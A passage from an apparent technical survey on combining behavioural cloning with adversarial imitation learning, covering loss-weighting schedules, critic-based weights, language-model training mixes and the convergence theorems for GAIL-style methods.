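*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) describes a similar drift in language models. Reinforcement learning scales each update by its advantage, which is how much better an output did than expected, and the advantages shrink as training progresses. Supervised updates have no such scaling. In adversarial imitation, the rewards also flatten as the policy approaches the expert, so the same drift seems likely. The drift may reverse in implementations that rescale the advantages in every batch, because the adversarial gradient then keeps its size even when the advantages are only noise, while the cloning gradient shrinks as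 the policy fits the data.

*Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration* (2026) gives a formula for how much an additional loss helps a reinforcement-learning step. Its additional loss trains a language model to predict several coming words at once, but the algebra also applies to cloning. Let $g_R$ be the direction that improves the return, $g_C$ the direction that improves cloning, $\lambda$ the weight on cloning, $h$ the step size and $M$ a bound on how quickly the gradient of the return changes. Adding the cloning loss changes the guaranteed improvement in return by

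$$\Delta = h\lambda(1-Mh)\,\langle g_R,g_C\rangle-\frac{Mh^2\lambda^2}{2}\,\|g_C\|^2$$

The first term is positive if the two directions broadly agree. The second is a cost that grows with the square of the weight. The best weight is therefore

$$\lambda^*=\frac{(1-Mh)\,\langle g_R,g_C\rangle}{Mh\,\|g_C\|^2}$$

If $Mh=0.1$, the return gradient has length 1, the cloning gradient has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.2, then the best weight is 0.9. If the cloning gradient is ten times longer, the best weight falls to 0.09, and if the two gradients point in opposing directions, no positive weight helps. These quantities change during training, so the paper recalculates its coefficient as it goes. Its reward is given, however. When the reward is learned, the objective that $g_R$ is meant to improve also changes, and the formula covers only the current step.

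### Annealing the weight

Jena and colleagues avoid choosing one value by starting with pure cloning and reducing the weight over time:

$$\alpha_t = 0.5^{\,t/10}$$

at iteration $t$. The weight halves every ten iterations, falls to about 10% after 33 and drops below 1% after 67, after which training is almost pure GAIL. They set the half-life to half the number of passes that plain cloning needed to converge, and used the same value for all tasks.

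Their method starts from random weights rather than from a policy already trained by cloning. In the early iterations, the policy learns mostly by cloning while the discriminator and critic train on its runs, so these iterations also warm up both networks.

The scores below come from the same experiment in which cloning followed by GAIL scored 14 on Hopper. The figures after ± show the spread over test runs.

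| Robot | GAIL from random weights | Annealed cloning weight | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,036 ± 721 | 3,554 ± 166 | 3,593 |
| Walker2d | 6,718 ± 935 | 6,800 ± 388 | 6,513 |
| Ant | 2,733 ± 1,108 | 3,942 ± 945 | 4,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,547 ± 117 | 4,558 ± 90 | 4,501 |
| Reacher | −9.8 ± 2.3 | −8.0 ± 2.7 | −3.9 |

The annealed method never collapsed, and it came close to the expert on every robot except Reacher. Its final scores were clearly higher than GAIL's only on Hopper and Ant, and three seeds are few for a method whose results vary this much. The better argument for the method is that it learned faster than GAIL on the robots and in the grid world. On Car Racing, Jena and colleagues report that it needed at least ten times less practice and reached a final score of 733, compared with 695 for cloning and 740 for the expert.

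They also compared annealing with fixed weights, using a single recorded run per robot to make overfitting more likely. With higher fixed weights, the policy learned faster at first but ended with lower scores. Annealing the weight gave fast learning and the highest final scores, most visibly on Ant and Walker2d. This is what one would expect if the cloning loss is useful early but later keeps the policy fitted to the quirks of one run.

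Another of their experiments makes it less clear how much the learned reward contributes. They fixed $\alpha$ at 0.5 and never trained the discriminator, so the reward contained no information about the expert. The policy still learned faster than GAIL and ended up performing better than plain cloning. They argue that random rewards make the policy less certain in states outside the demonstrations, where a cloned policy tends to give wrong actions high probability.

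That is plausible, but another possible explanation is the GAIL reward's built-in bias towards long runs. When Jena and colleagues trained on the random reward alone, however, the score rose only on Hopper. A third possible explanation is that the cloning baseline had fewer demonstrations. If either alternative is right, the annealed method's lead over GAIL in the early iterations could come largely from cloning.

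### Cloning as a bonus for the expert's actions

Jena and colleagues also offer an interpretation of the weighted loss. With $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ for the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, they rewrite the cloning loss as an average over the learner's own runs:

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

A policy-gradient loss has the same form, with the advantage $A(s,a)$ in place of the ratio. The combined loss therefore acts like GAIL with the advantage

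$$\alpha\,\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}+(1-\alpha)\,A(s,a)$$

Cloning adds a bonus for taking the expert's action, and the bonus is largest where the learner rarely takes that action. The bonus doesn't depend on what happens later in the run, which $A$ accounts for.

The algebra up to this point is correct, provided the learner sometimes visits every pair the expert visits. But $\rho_E$ is unknown, so Jena and colleagues replace it with an indicator that is 1 for pairs in the dataset and 0 otherwise. They say the bonus is then close to 1 when the learner does what the expert does.

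Replacing $\rho_E$ with the indicator changes the scale of the ratio. Suppose the expert visits 200 pairs equally often, so that $\rho_E$ is 0.005 for each. For a perfect imitator, $\rho_\pi$ is also 0.005, so the true ratio is 1, but with the indicator it is $1/0.005=200$. A nominal weight of 0.5 would then give cloning 200 times its intended influence relative to $A$.

Continuous states pose a bigger problem, because the learner will almost never reproduce a recorded posture and torque exactly. The indicator would therefore be 0 for everything the learner does, and it would never receive the bonus.

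Neither problem undermines the experimental results, because the algorithm's loss averages the log-probability directly over the demonstrations and needs neither density. The indicator matters only to someone who implements the bonus as written. A discriminator would estimate the ratio better, since $(1-D)/D$ equals $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ when the discriminator is ideal.

### What the cloning loss does in the torque game

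The one-state torque game shows how the cloning loss affects the circling between policy and reward. It is only an illustration, with one parameter per player and no critic. As before, the expert's torque is 0, the policy's is $\theta$, and the expert's lead under the reward $\psi$ is $\theta\psi$. Now suppose the demonstrations contain an error, so that a clone would apply torque $b$. The policy minimises

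$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta\psi+\frac{\alpha}{2}(\theta-b)^2$$

and the reward player maximises $\theta\psi$ as before, without any weighting. Simultaneous updates with step size $h$ give

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta-h\big[(1-\alpha)\psi+\alpha(\theta-b)\big],\qquad \psi_{\mathrm{new}}=\psi+h\theta$$

As long as the players circle, which they do for $\alpha$ below about 0.83, each step multiplies the size of the circling by

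$$\sqrt{1-h\alpha+h^2(1-\alpha)}$$

This is below 1 exactly when $\alpha>h(1-\alpha)$. With $h=0.1$, the cloning weight must exceed about 0.09. The same condition ensures convergence for larger $\alpha$ below 1.

Adding the penalty $\tfrac12\psi^2$ on the reward damps the circling much faster, but it also changes the point to which the policy converges. At that point, the penalised reward has $\psi=\theta$. Substituting this into the policy's update gives $(1-\alpha)\theta+\alpha(\theta-b)=0$, so $\theta=\alpha b$.

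| Cloning weight $\alpha$ | Size of circling after 100 steps, no reward penalty | Size of circling after 100 steps, with reward penalty | Resting torque with reward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.007 | $0.05b$ |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.003 | $0.2b$ |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0005 | $0.5b$ |

Sizes are multiples of the starting size, with $h=0.1$.

Without the penalty, the policy settles at the correct torque of 0 whenever the cloning weight is large enough to damp the circling, because the reward grows until it cancels the clone's error. A regularised reward can't grow that far, so some of the error remains. With a penalty ten times as strong and $\alpha=0.5$, the policy keeps 91% of the error. A heavily regularised discriminator and a large fixed cloning weight are therefore a bad combination if the clone has a systematic error.

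Annealing $\alpha$ to zero removes the bias but also the damping. With the half-life of ten and one update per iteration, the weight falls below 0.09 after 35 steps. Without a reward penalty, the circling then grows again.

Lowering the cloning weight during training can also make the policy overshoot the expert. Suppose the policy starts as the clone, with $b=1$, and the reward starts at zero. In the early steps, cloning holds the torque near 1 while the reward against it builds up. When the cloning weight falls, that reward drives the torque to −1.37 by step 40, further from the expert than the clone was. With the reward penalty, the overshoot is only −0.09.

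Annealing works best in the game when the clone is good and the reward is bad. A perfect clone with an initial reward of $\psi=1$ strays to −0.58 under the penalised game alone. Adding the annealed cloning loss limits this to −0.15, because the penalty shrinks the bad reward while cloning holds the policy in place. Real training adds noise, a critic and many states, and the weighted loss has no convergence proof. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyses a different objective, adversarial imitation with a regularised reward and policy.

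### Letting the critic set the weight

A fixed schedule reduces the cloning weight at the same rate whether or not the policy has improved. Several methods instead use the critic's estimates to set the weight.

The oldest version covered here is the Q-filter from *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017). It applies the cloning loss only in recorded states where the critic's estimate is higher for the demonstrator's action than for the policy's own. When the reward is given rather than learned, this lets the policy depart from a demonstrator who made mistakes.

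A Q-filter can switch the cloning loss on and off too abruptly. *SCAPE* (2021) notes that the switching tends to make the gradients oscillate, which prevents convergence. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every run with a Q-filter did worse than runs with a smoothly decreasing weight. The paper suggests abrupt switching and the critic's early errors as causes. Another difficulty is that a discriminator gives expert pairs high rewards, so the critic will usually prefer the recorded action and the filter will rarely switch cloning off.

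Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Watch and Match*, use a softer version in a method they call ROT, for regularized optimal transport. It starts from a cloned policy and maximises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big]-0.03\,\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|a_E-\pi(s_E)\|^2\big]$$

where $s_E$ and $a_E$ come from the demonstrations. The weight $\alpha$ is the fraction of states, in a batch from the learner's own practice, where the critic rates the original clone's action above the current policy's. If the critic prefers the clone in 80% of states, $\alpha$ is 0.8. As the policy overtakes the clone, the weight falls without a preset schedule.

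ROT has no discriminator, so it doesn't train a second network against the policy. After each run, it pairs the run's observations with those of a demonstration so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The reward at each step is minus the distance for that step's pairing. The reward still changes somewhat during training, because the network that turns camera images into the features ROT compares is also learning, but the copy of that network used for the reward updates only every 20,000 steps.

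On 14 tasks with a real robot arm, Haldar and colleagues used one demonstration per task and an hour of practice, about 6,000 steps. They tested each policy from 20 starting positions.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Cloning only | 36.1% |
| Cloning, then a discriminator's reward with the adaptive weight | 14.6% |
| Cloning, then ROT | 90.1% |

The middle row, the important one for adversarial imitation, uses the same cloned start and adaptive weight as ROT but takes its reward from Discriminator-Actor-Critic. Haldar and colleagues attribute its poor result to slow early learning. But slow learning alone would have left the policy at about 36%, so the hour of practice must have damaged the clone despite the adaptive weight. In simulation, with far more practice, the same combination outperformed Discriminator-Actor-Critic trained from scratch.

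The formula may explain why the protection can fail early. At the start, the policy and the clone are identical, so the critic rates them equally and $\alpha$ is zero. The first updates then move the policy towards actions that the untrained critic overrates, so it rates the policy above the clone. The weight $\alpha$ rises only after practice has corrected the critic's estimates. ROT has the same weakness in principle, but its reward gives the critic a steadier target to learn.

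On 20 simulated tasks with camera images, ROT reached 90% of the expert's performance 7.8 times faster on average than the best competing method. Two tasks, with speed-ups of 35 and 50, account for more than half of that average. The median speed-up is about 3.7, and on one task ROT was slower. The main competitors started from random weights, so these speed-ups include the benefit of starting from a cloned policy.

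The ablations separate these effects better. Starting from a cloned policy without the cloning loss made little difference to learning speed. The cloning loss helped even from a random start, and combining it with a cloned start worked best. The adaptive weight matched, and sometimes beat, a carefully designed linear decay over the first 20,000 steps, with less variation between seeds on some tasks. It also removes the need to design the decay. The factor of 0.03 and a reward scale of 10 still have to be chosen, though Haldar and colleagues report that results were not very sensitive to the 0.03.

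### Scaling by the size of the critic's estimates

*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with the problem of units directly. Its algorithm, TD3+BC, learns from a fixed dataset that includes rewards. It maximises

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{k}{\text{mean of }|Q|}$$

with $k=2.5$. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared error is at most 4 per action dimension, while $Q$ can have any scale. Dividing by the mean size of $Q$ keeps the first term at about 2.5 whatever the reward's units are.

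This rule sets the cloning weight to $\alpha=1/(1+\lambda)$. If the mean size of $Q$ is 69, $\alpha$ is 0.97, and if it is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.29. The same $k$ can therefore give very different values of $\alpha$, so a reported $\alpha$ means little without the reward's scale. In the paper's tests, $k=2$ and $k=3$ worked equally well, while $k=1$ and $k=4$ did worse on some datasets.

This rule works poorly with GAIL's reward. Suppose the critic estimates 69 for one action and 70 for another. Most of each estimate comes from the 0.69 reward that every step earns, which doesn't help to tell which action is better. After scaling, the estimates differ by only 0.036. Subtracting their average first gives −0.5 and 0.5, and the scaled difference is then 5. Anyone who uses this rule with a learned reward should therefore centre the estimates first, or scale by their spread instead of their size.

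Bounding the learned reward also helps. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) keeps its discriminator's reward between 0 and 1 before weighting it against a separate task reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, this caps the learned part of the return at 100 times its weight, though its scale can still drift within that limit.

*One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) adjusts the cloning coefficient from the recent history of the loss. The coefficient rises by 20% if the loss exceeds five times its moving average and falls by 20% if the loss drops below a fifth of that average. Otherwise it doesn't change, so the rule mainly responds to sudden spikes. The dataset again includes the reward.

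Another option is to multiply the two signals instead of adding them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) weights each recorded action's cloning loss in proportion to $\exp(\lambda Q(s,a))$, which follows from the KL-regularised update. With the sum of losses, the policy could move towards actions that are missing from the data, and errors in the estimated values of those actions often made the critic's loss explode. Weighting greatly reduced this problem because the policy only copies recorded actions. But weighting does little if all the data come from one good expert, since every action should then get roughly the same weight.

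### Balancing the losses in language models

Much recent work on balancing supervised and reinforcement losses concerns language models. The supervised loss trains the model to clone worked answers, but the reward usually comes from a fixed source, such as checking the final answer, so these studies don't deal with a reward that changes during training.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, use the same weighted sum as Jena and colleagues, but with a weight that decays during training. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model by cloning alone, on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell for the first few passes through the data, rose above the starting level, and then declined slightly as the model overfitted.

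The decaying weight worked better than cloning followed by reinforcement learning, but the reward still dropped at first and the model took on the expert's wordy style. Zhang and colleagues therefore also weight each word fragment, or token, in the demonstrations by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. A token with $p=0.5$ gets a weight of 0.25, and one with $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$ gets about 0.01. This concentrates training on tokens that the model rates as neither very unlikely nor almost certain.

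In these experiments, training on the demonstrations disrupts a capable model, whereas on Hopper the adversarial updates disrupted a policy that had learned from the demonstrations. The token weights would matter less for a policy that is already a clone of the same expert.

*Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) found that supervised training before reinforcement learning helped mostly in the early stages, and concluded that only some supervised updates help raise the reward. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) measured a conflict ratio between the two gradients that stayed close to 0.5 throughout joint training. If this ratio is the share of parameters that the two losses push in opposite directions, two unrelated gradients would also score about 0.5, and the result would suggest that the losses mostly pull in unrelated directions rather than opposite ones.

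Other methods set the weight from a measure of progress, and these depend on details that imitation with a learned reward lacks.

- *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains agents to predict what they will observe next, alongside reinforcement learning. The weight on prediction is $1-\bar R/R_{\max}$, where $\bar R$ is the average return of a group of attempts and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible. A group at 80% of the maximum gets a weight of 0.2. A discriminator's reward has no such fixed scale, because the same behaviour can score lower after the discriminator improves.
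- *SRFT* (2025) sets the supervised weight to $0.5\,e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. For a language model, $H$ is never negative and the weight never exceeds 0.5. For continuous actions, $H$ can be negative. A clone with three independent torques of width 0.05 has $H\approx-4.7$, which would give a weight of about 57.

Two studies outside language modelling learn the reward signal from demonstrations. In *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) trained opponents in a turn-based strategy game to imitate individual players, using cloning, GAIL and PPO together. They tried cloning strengths between 0.4 and 1.0 and chose 0.4, which gave the best game score after 200,000 steps. That was the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have done better. The final agents also received a reward for playing well, and they copied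 the players' movements better than their attacks.

*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) puts the discriminator's output inside the cloning loss. The discriminator scores how expert-like each recorded pair in a mixed dataset is, and the policy clones the data weighted according to those scores. This stage has no separate adversarial loss to balance, so it doesn't need $\alpha$. However, the policy learns only from recorded actions and can't correct its drift until it trains in the environment.

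## What the convergence theorems guarantee

Most of these methods have no proof that training converges. The theory mainly covers adversarial imitation without a cloning loss, often with training that starts from an uninformed policy. It is still useful to someone with a cloned policy because it shows which parts of the procedure have a guarantee. But "convergence" has several meanings in this literature, and some don't guarantee a single good policy.

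### What converges

The torque game, in which the policy applies torque $\theta$ and the reward has slope $\psi$, shows how an average can converge while the policy itself does not. With simultaneous updates of size $h$, each torque equals the change in $\psi$ that it causes, divided by $h$. The changes add up, so the average torque over $K$ rounds is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\theta_k=\frac{\psi_K-\psi_0}{hK}$$

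If we start at $\theta=1$, $\psi=0$ and set $h=1/\sqrt K$, the distance from the saddle never exceeds 1.65. The average torque is therefore at most $1.65/\sqrt K$ in size, although the torque itself keeps circling.

| Rounds $K$ | Step size $h$ | Last torque | Average torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | −1.41 | −0.085 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.42 | −0.008 |

A theorem about the average is therefore compatible with a last policy that is worse than the first.

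Theorists use a mixed policy to turn the average into something a robot can execute. It picks one of the $K$ policies at random before each run and follows it to the end, so its expected return is exactly the average of the $K$ returns. In the 100-round game, the mixed policy applies torques between about −1.6 and 1.4. The errors cancel only because every reward in the game is linear in the torque. If the true reward were $-a^2$, which is outside that class, the mixed policy would lose about 0.91, only slightly less than the starting torque's loss of 1.

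Some theorems guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, where following the gradient no longer changes either player. Such a point can be a bad solution. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 if it takes the right action at both of two steps, and 0 otherwise. If it takes the right action with probability $p_1$ at the first step and $p_2$ at the second, its return is $p_1p_2$. At $p_1=p_2=0$ the gradient is zero, because raising one probability doesn't increase the return while the other is zero. The policy is therefore stationary with the lowest possible return, an outcome that a global convergence guarantee would rule out. In *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, Guan, Xu and Liang (2020) point out that an earlier analysis of GAIL by Chen and colleagues guaranteed only a stationary point.

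### Why the average approaches the expert

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) proves a global convergence result for the mixed policy by bounding the regret, which is the total shortfall from the expert over all $K$ rounds. If the regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

To simplify the argument, we assume exact Q-values, unlimited demonstrations and finitely many actions. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, $r_w(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, with values between 0 and 1, and each run lasts $H$ steps.

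1. Pick any reward $r_*$ in the class, with weights $w_*$. In round $k$, the policy is $\pi_k$ and the current reward is $r_k$, with weights $w_k$. Write $\ell_r(\pi_k)=J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi_k)$ for the expert's lead under a reward $r$, and split the lead under $r_*$:

$$\ell_{r_*}(\pi_k)=\underbrace{\ell_{r_k}(\pi_k)}_{\text{policy shortfall}}+\underbrace{\ell_{r_*}(\pi_k)-\ell_{r_k}(\pi_k)}_{\text{reward shortfall}}$$

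2. Rewrite the policy shortfall as an average over states in the expert's runs:

$$\ell_{r_k}(\pi_k)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_a\big(\pi_E(a\mid s_t)-\pi_k(a\mid s_t)\big)\,Q_k(s_t,a)\Big]$$

   This identity, the performance difference lemma, is useful because the expert's states don't change as the policy learns.

3. Apply the KL-regularised update with step size $\eta$. In every state, it satisfies

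$$\eta\sum_a(\pi_E-\pi_k)\,Q_k\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|\pi_k)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|\pi_{k+1})+\frac{\eta^2H^2}{2}$$

   If the critic rates the expert's actions well above the policy's, the update has to bring the policy closer to the expert.

4. Add up the rounds. Each KL term cancels with its neighbour, so only the first one remains, apart from a final term that can only help. With $D$ for the KL divergence from the expert to the starting policy, summed over an expert run, the total policy shortfall is at most $D/\eta+\eta KH^3/2$.

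5. Treat the reward player in the same way. Gradient steps of size $\delta$ bring $w_k$ closer to $w_*$ whenever $r_*$ would have given the expert a clearly larger lead. The distances cancel between rounds, and the total reward shortfall is at most $\|w_1-w_*\|^2/(2\delta)+\delta KG^2/2$, where $G$ bounds the size of the gradient.

6. Divide by $K$ and make both step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt K$. Every term is then of order $1/\sqrt K$. Since $r_*$ was arbitrary, the bound holds for every reward in the class.

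The errors from the starting policy and the starting reward both shrink with more rounds, as in Xu and colleagues' bound for a cloned start. With the best step size, the policy part of the bound is $\sqrt{2DH^3/K}$. A clone that gives the right action a probability of 0.9 has a $D$ 6.6 times smaller than a policy that chooses between two actions at random, so this part reaches a given size in 6.6 times fewer rounds, but cloning doesn't reduce the reward part.

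The bound also does not rule out the clone's initial collapse. A regret of $H\sqrt K$ over 10,000 runs is 100 times the largest possible loss per run, so a policy could fail completely in its first 100 runs, match the expert in the other 9,900 and still satisfy such a bound.

### The main theorems

Only one result here covers the last policy, and it applies to linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost is quadratic. In *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) alternate gradient steps on the policy and the cost function, using exact gradients and a strongly convex penalty on the cost. The policy and cost function together converge to a unique saddle point. Under further conditions on the saddle point and the step sizes, their distance from it eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor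 per step.

The starting policy must keep the system stable, meaning that the state doesn't grow without limit. A cloned policy could meet that requirement. The step sizes must also make the cost change slowly enough, relative to the policy, to keep the system stable, but not so slowly that the convergence proof no longer holds.

The penalty on the cost function can move the saddle point away from the expert's policy. Cai and colleagues show that without a penalty, the policy at the saddle point is the expert's. With a penalty, the inequalities behind that result allow the policy to do worse than the expert under the true cost, by at most the penalty on the true cost minus the penalty on the learned one.

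Zhang and colleagues prove the $1/\sqrt K$ rate for the mixed policy with two-layer neural networks. A very wide network barely moves from its initial weights during training, so it behaves almost like a weighted sum of fixed features, and the regret argument relies on this. The required width grows as $K^6$. For the 500 rounds in Ho and Ermon's setup, that is about $1.6\times10^{16}$ units, ignoring constants, while the networks that collapsed on Hopper had 64 per layer. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy initialised by behavioural cloning, because the policy, reward and critic start from the same random weights and the first policy chooses its actions uniformly.

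Guan and colleagues allow nonlinear rewards, provided that the objective is strongly concave in the reward's parameters. This means that it curves downwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. In the torque game, subtracting $\tfrac c2\psi^2$ is enough. Their algorithms also train the reward almost to its optimum before each policy step. In the torque game, the optimum is $\psi=\theta/c$, and the policy's update becomes

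$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\Big(1-\frac hc\Big)\theta$$

The circling disappears because the reward no longer lags behind the policy. With $h=0.1$ and $c=1$, the torque falls to 0.00003 times its starting value in 100 steps. Four kinds of policy update reach the $1/\sqrt K$ rate. An entropy-regularised version of trust region policy optimization, the algorithm family that GAIL originally used, reaches $1/K$ up to logarithmic factors.

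In *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021), the learner has to find out how the environment behaves while it practises, with finitely many states and actions. The learner and the critic each take one regularised step per round, and the critic adds a bonus to state-action pairs that the learner has rarely tried. Over $K$ rounds, the regret is of order $\sqrt K$ plus an error proportional to $K$ that depends on the number of demonstrations. Dividing by $K$ turns the second term into a constant, which more practice doesn't reduce.

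Later work replaces the table of states with functions that generalise between them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, assume that the dynamics and the reward are both linear in $d$ features. Their regret, up to logarithmic factors, is

$$H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt K+\frac{KH^{3/2}d}{\sqrt N}$$

for $N$ demonstrations. They also give a version for a fixed additional dataset, with a pessimistic critic in place of an optimistic one. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) covers more general function classes by learning a model of the environment, and its reward player still relies on a $\sqrt K$ regret bound. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) extends the theory to learners that reuse data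 from earlier policies.

For general function classes, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* proves a rate faster than $1/\sqrt K$, but only for a regularised version of the game. Its algorithm penalises large rewards and adds a KL penalty for deviating from a reference policy. The gap in the regularised game measures how far the mixed policy and the averaged reward together are from a saddle point. With $K$ runs and $N$ demonstrations, this gap is of order $1/K+1/N$, up to logarithmic factors.

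| | Setting | Main requirements | Rate | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | linear dynamics, quadratic cost | exact gradients, penalised cost, stable start | eventually a fixed factor per step | last policy and cost |
| Zhang and colleagues | two-layer networks, finitely many actions | extremely wide networks, policies that cover the expert's states | $1/\sqrt K$ | mixed policy |
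| Guan and colleagues | mostly finite states and actions | strong concavity in the reward's parameters, reward nearly optimal at each step | $1/\sqrt K$ or $1/K$ | average over policies |
| Shani and colleagues | finite states and actions | optimistic critic | $1/\sqrt K$ plus a demonstration error | average over policies |
| Liu and colleagues | dynamics and reward linear in features | optimistic critic | $1/\sqrt K+1/\sqrt N$ | average over policies |
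| *Provable Benefits of Regularization* | general function classes | optimistic critic, regularised policy and reward | $1/K+1/N$, regularised gap only | mixed policy and averaged reward |

The theory doesn't support a blanket claim that the game is more efficient than cloning. Two recent algorithms for general function classes need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations and $1/\epsilon^2$ practice runs to bring the ordinary imitation gap below $\epsilon$, according to the survey of rates in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*. When the expert is deterministic, cloning needs only about $1/\epsilon$ demonstrations and no practice runs, according to a bound by Foster and colleagues. These are worst-case bounds, and the cloning result assumes that the policy class contains the expert.

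### How far the assumptions are from practice

If $H=1{,}000$, $d=10$ and rewards are at most 1 per step, the true gap can't exceed 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the demonstration term in the bound of Liu and colleagues then falls below 1,000 only with more than 100,000 demonstrations, and the practice term only after a billion runs. GAIL matched the expert on Hopper with four recorded runs, so the bounds explain very little of its success.

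The theorems also assume a better critic than any real one. A simulator can't supply exact Q-values for a neural-network policy, and standard GAIL has no bonus for unfamiliar actions. Such a bonus would also be awkward for a cloned policy because it is largest for the actions the clone avoids, so it would send a walking Hopper into unfamiliar states. This exploration helps in the long-run average, but none of these theorems limits how much performance the clone loses in the meantime.

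Zhang and colleagues assume instead that every policy produced during training visits the expert's states reasonably often. A Hopper that falls immediately almost never reaches the postures of a steady gait, so the ratio of the expert's visits to its own is enormous. A good clone would satisfy the assumption at the start, but the assumption has to hold in every round, and early updates may damage the policy.

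Guan and colleagues need strong concavity, which they say a strongly convex penalty on the reward's parameters usually provides. In the worst case, the penalty has to outweigh a curvature of $2\sqrt q\,L/(1-\gamma)$, where $q$ is the number of parameters and $L$ limits how fast the reward's gradient can change. With 10,000 parameters and $\gamma=0.99$, that is $20{,}000L$. The final guarantee allows an imitation gap as large as the penalty's maximum, so a penalty this strong could make the guarantee too loose to be useful. Their algorithms also draw new expert data at every reward update, which someone with only four recordings can't do.

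Practitioners normally deploy the last policy or the best checkpoint, and rarely a random mixture of all 500. If the average gap under the true reward is small, at least one policy in the mixture must be good, but finding it requires a way to score policies. Guan and colleagues prove a more helpful result. For each policy, they take the largest lead, minus the penalty, that any allowed reward can give the expert, and they bound the average of these maxima. At least one policy therefore does well against all the rewards at once. Their algorithm nearly computes this maximum in every round, so it could in principle keep the policy with the lowest maximum.

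### Adding the cloning loss

None of the theorems in the table includes a cloning loss. One reason is that the cloning and inverse reinforcement learning terms of the combined objective are well behaved in different coordinates.

The return is $\sum\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in the occupancy measure $\rho$. Choosing at random between two policies before each run averages their occupancy measures, so the set of possible measures is convex. If the reward class is also convex, the game is convex-concave, and standard minimax theory covers it. Shani and colleagues note that this convexity is lost when the policy itself is the variable.

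The cloning loss doesn't have this structure. In a state with two actions, where the expert takes $a$, it equals

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)=-\log\frac{\rho_a}{\rho_a+\rho_b}=\log\Big(1+\frac{\rho_b}{\rho_a}\Big)$$

For fixed $\rho_a$, this curve is concave in $\rho_b$, but the argument needs it to be convex. A numerical example shows the problem.

| | Share of time in the state | Probability of the expert's action there | Cloning loss |
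|---|---|---|---|
| A policy that copies the expert | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| A policy that usually doesn't | 90% | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| Random choice between them before each run | 50% | 0.20 | 1.61 |

If the loss were convex, the mixture's loss would be at most 1.10, the average of the two imitators' losses. The actual loss is higher because the bad imitator spends more time in the state and so accounts for most of the mixture's behaviour there.

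Switching to action probabilities makes the cloning loss convex, since $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is convex in $\pi$, but it makes the return neither convex nor concave. In the two-action task, the return $p_1p_2$ is 0 when both probabilities are 0 and 1 when both are 1, but only 0.25 halfway between, so it is not concave. It is not convex either, because the policies $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both earn 0 while their midpoint earns 0.25.

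This rules out proofs that treat the combined objective as a convex-concave game, but it doesn't show that training fails to converge. The regret argument needs less than full convexity, and in an idealised case it still works. Assume unlimited demonstrations, finitely many states and actions, and exact Q-values, and replace $Q_k$ in the policy update with

$$G_k(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_k(s,a)+\alpha\,\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}$$

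The added ratio is the cloning loss's push towards the expert's actions in each state. In the second step of the argument, it contributes

$$\alpha\Big(\sum_a\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)^2}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}-1\Big)$$

which is never negative. The bound on the whole sum therefore also bounds $(1-\alpha)$ times the policy shortfall. The mixed policy's gap remains of order $1/\sqrt K$ for any fixed $\alpha$ below 1, as long as the policy never gives the expert's actions less than some fixed minimum probability.

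With few demonstrations, the recorded frequencies replace $\pi_E$ in the ratio, and the contribution can become negative. Suppose the expert chooses between two actions at random, and the only recording of a state shows the first. For a policy that always takes the first action there, the bracket equals −0.5. The bound then allows a lasting gap proportional to $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. A deterministic expert avoids this problem because one recording shows the only action it takes in that state.

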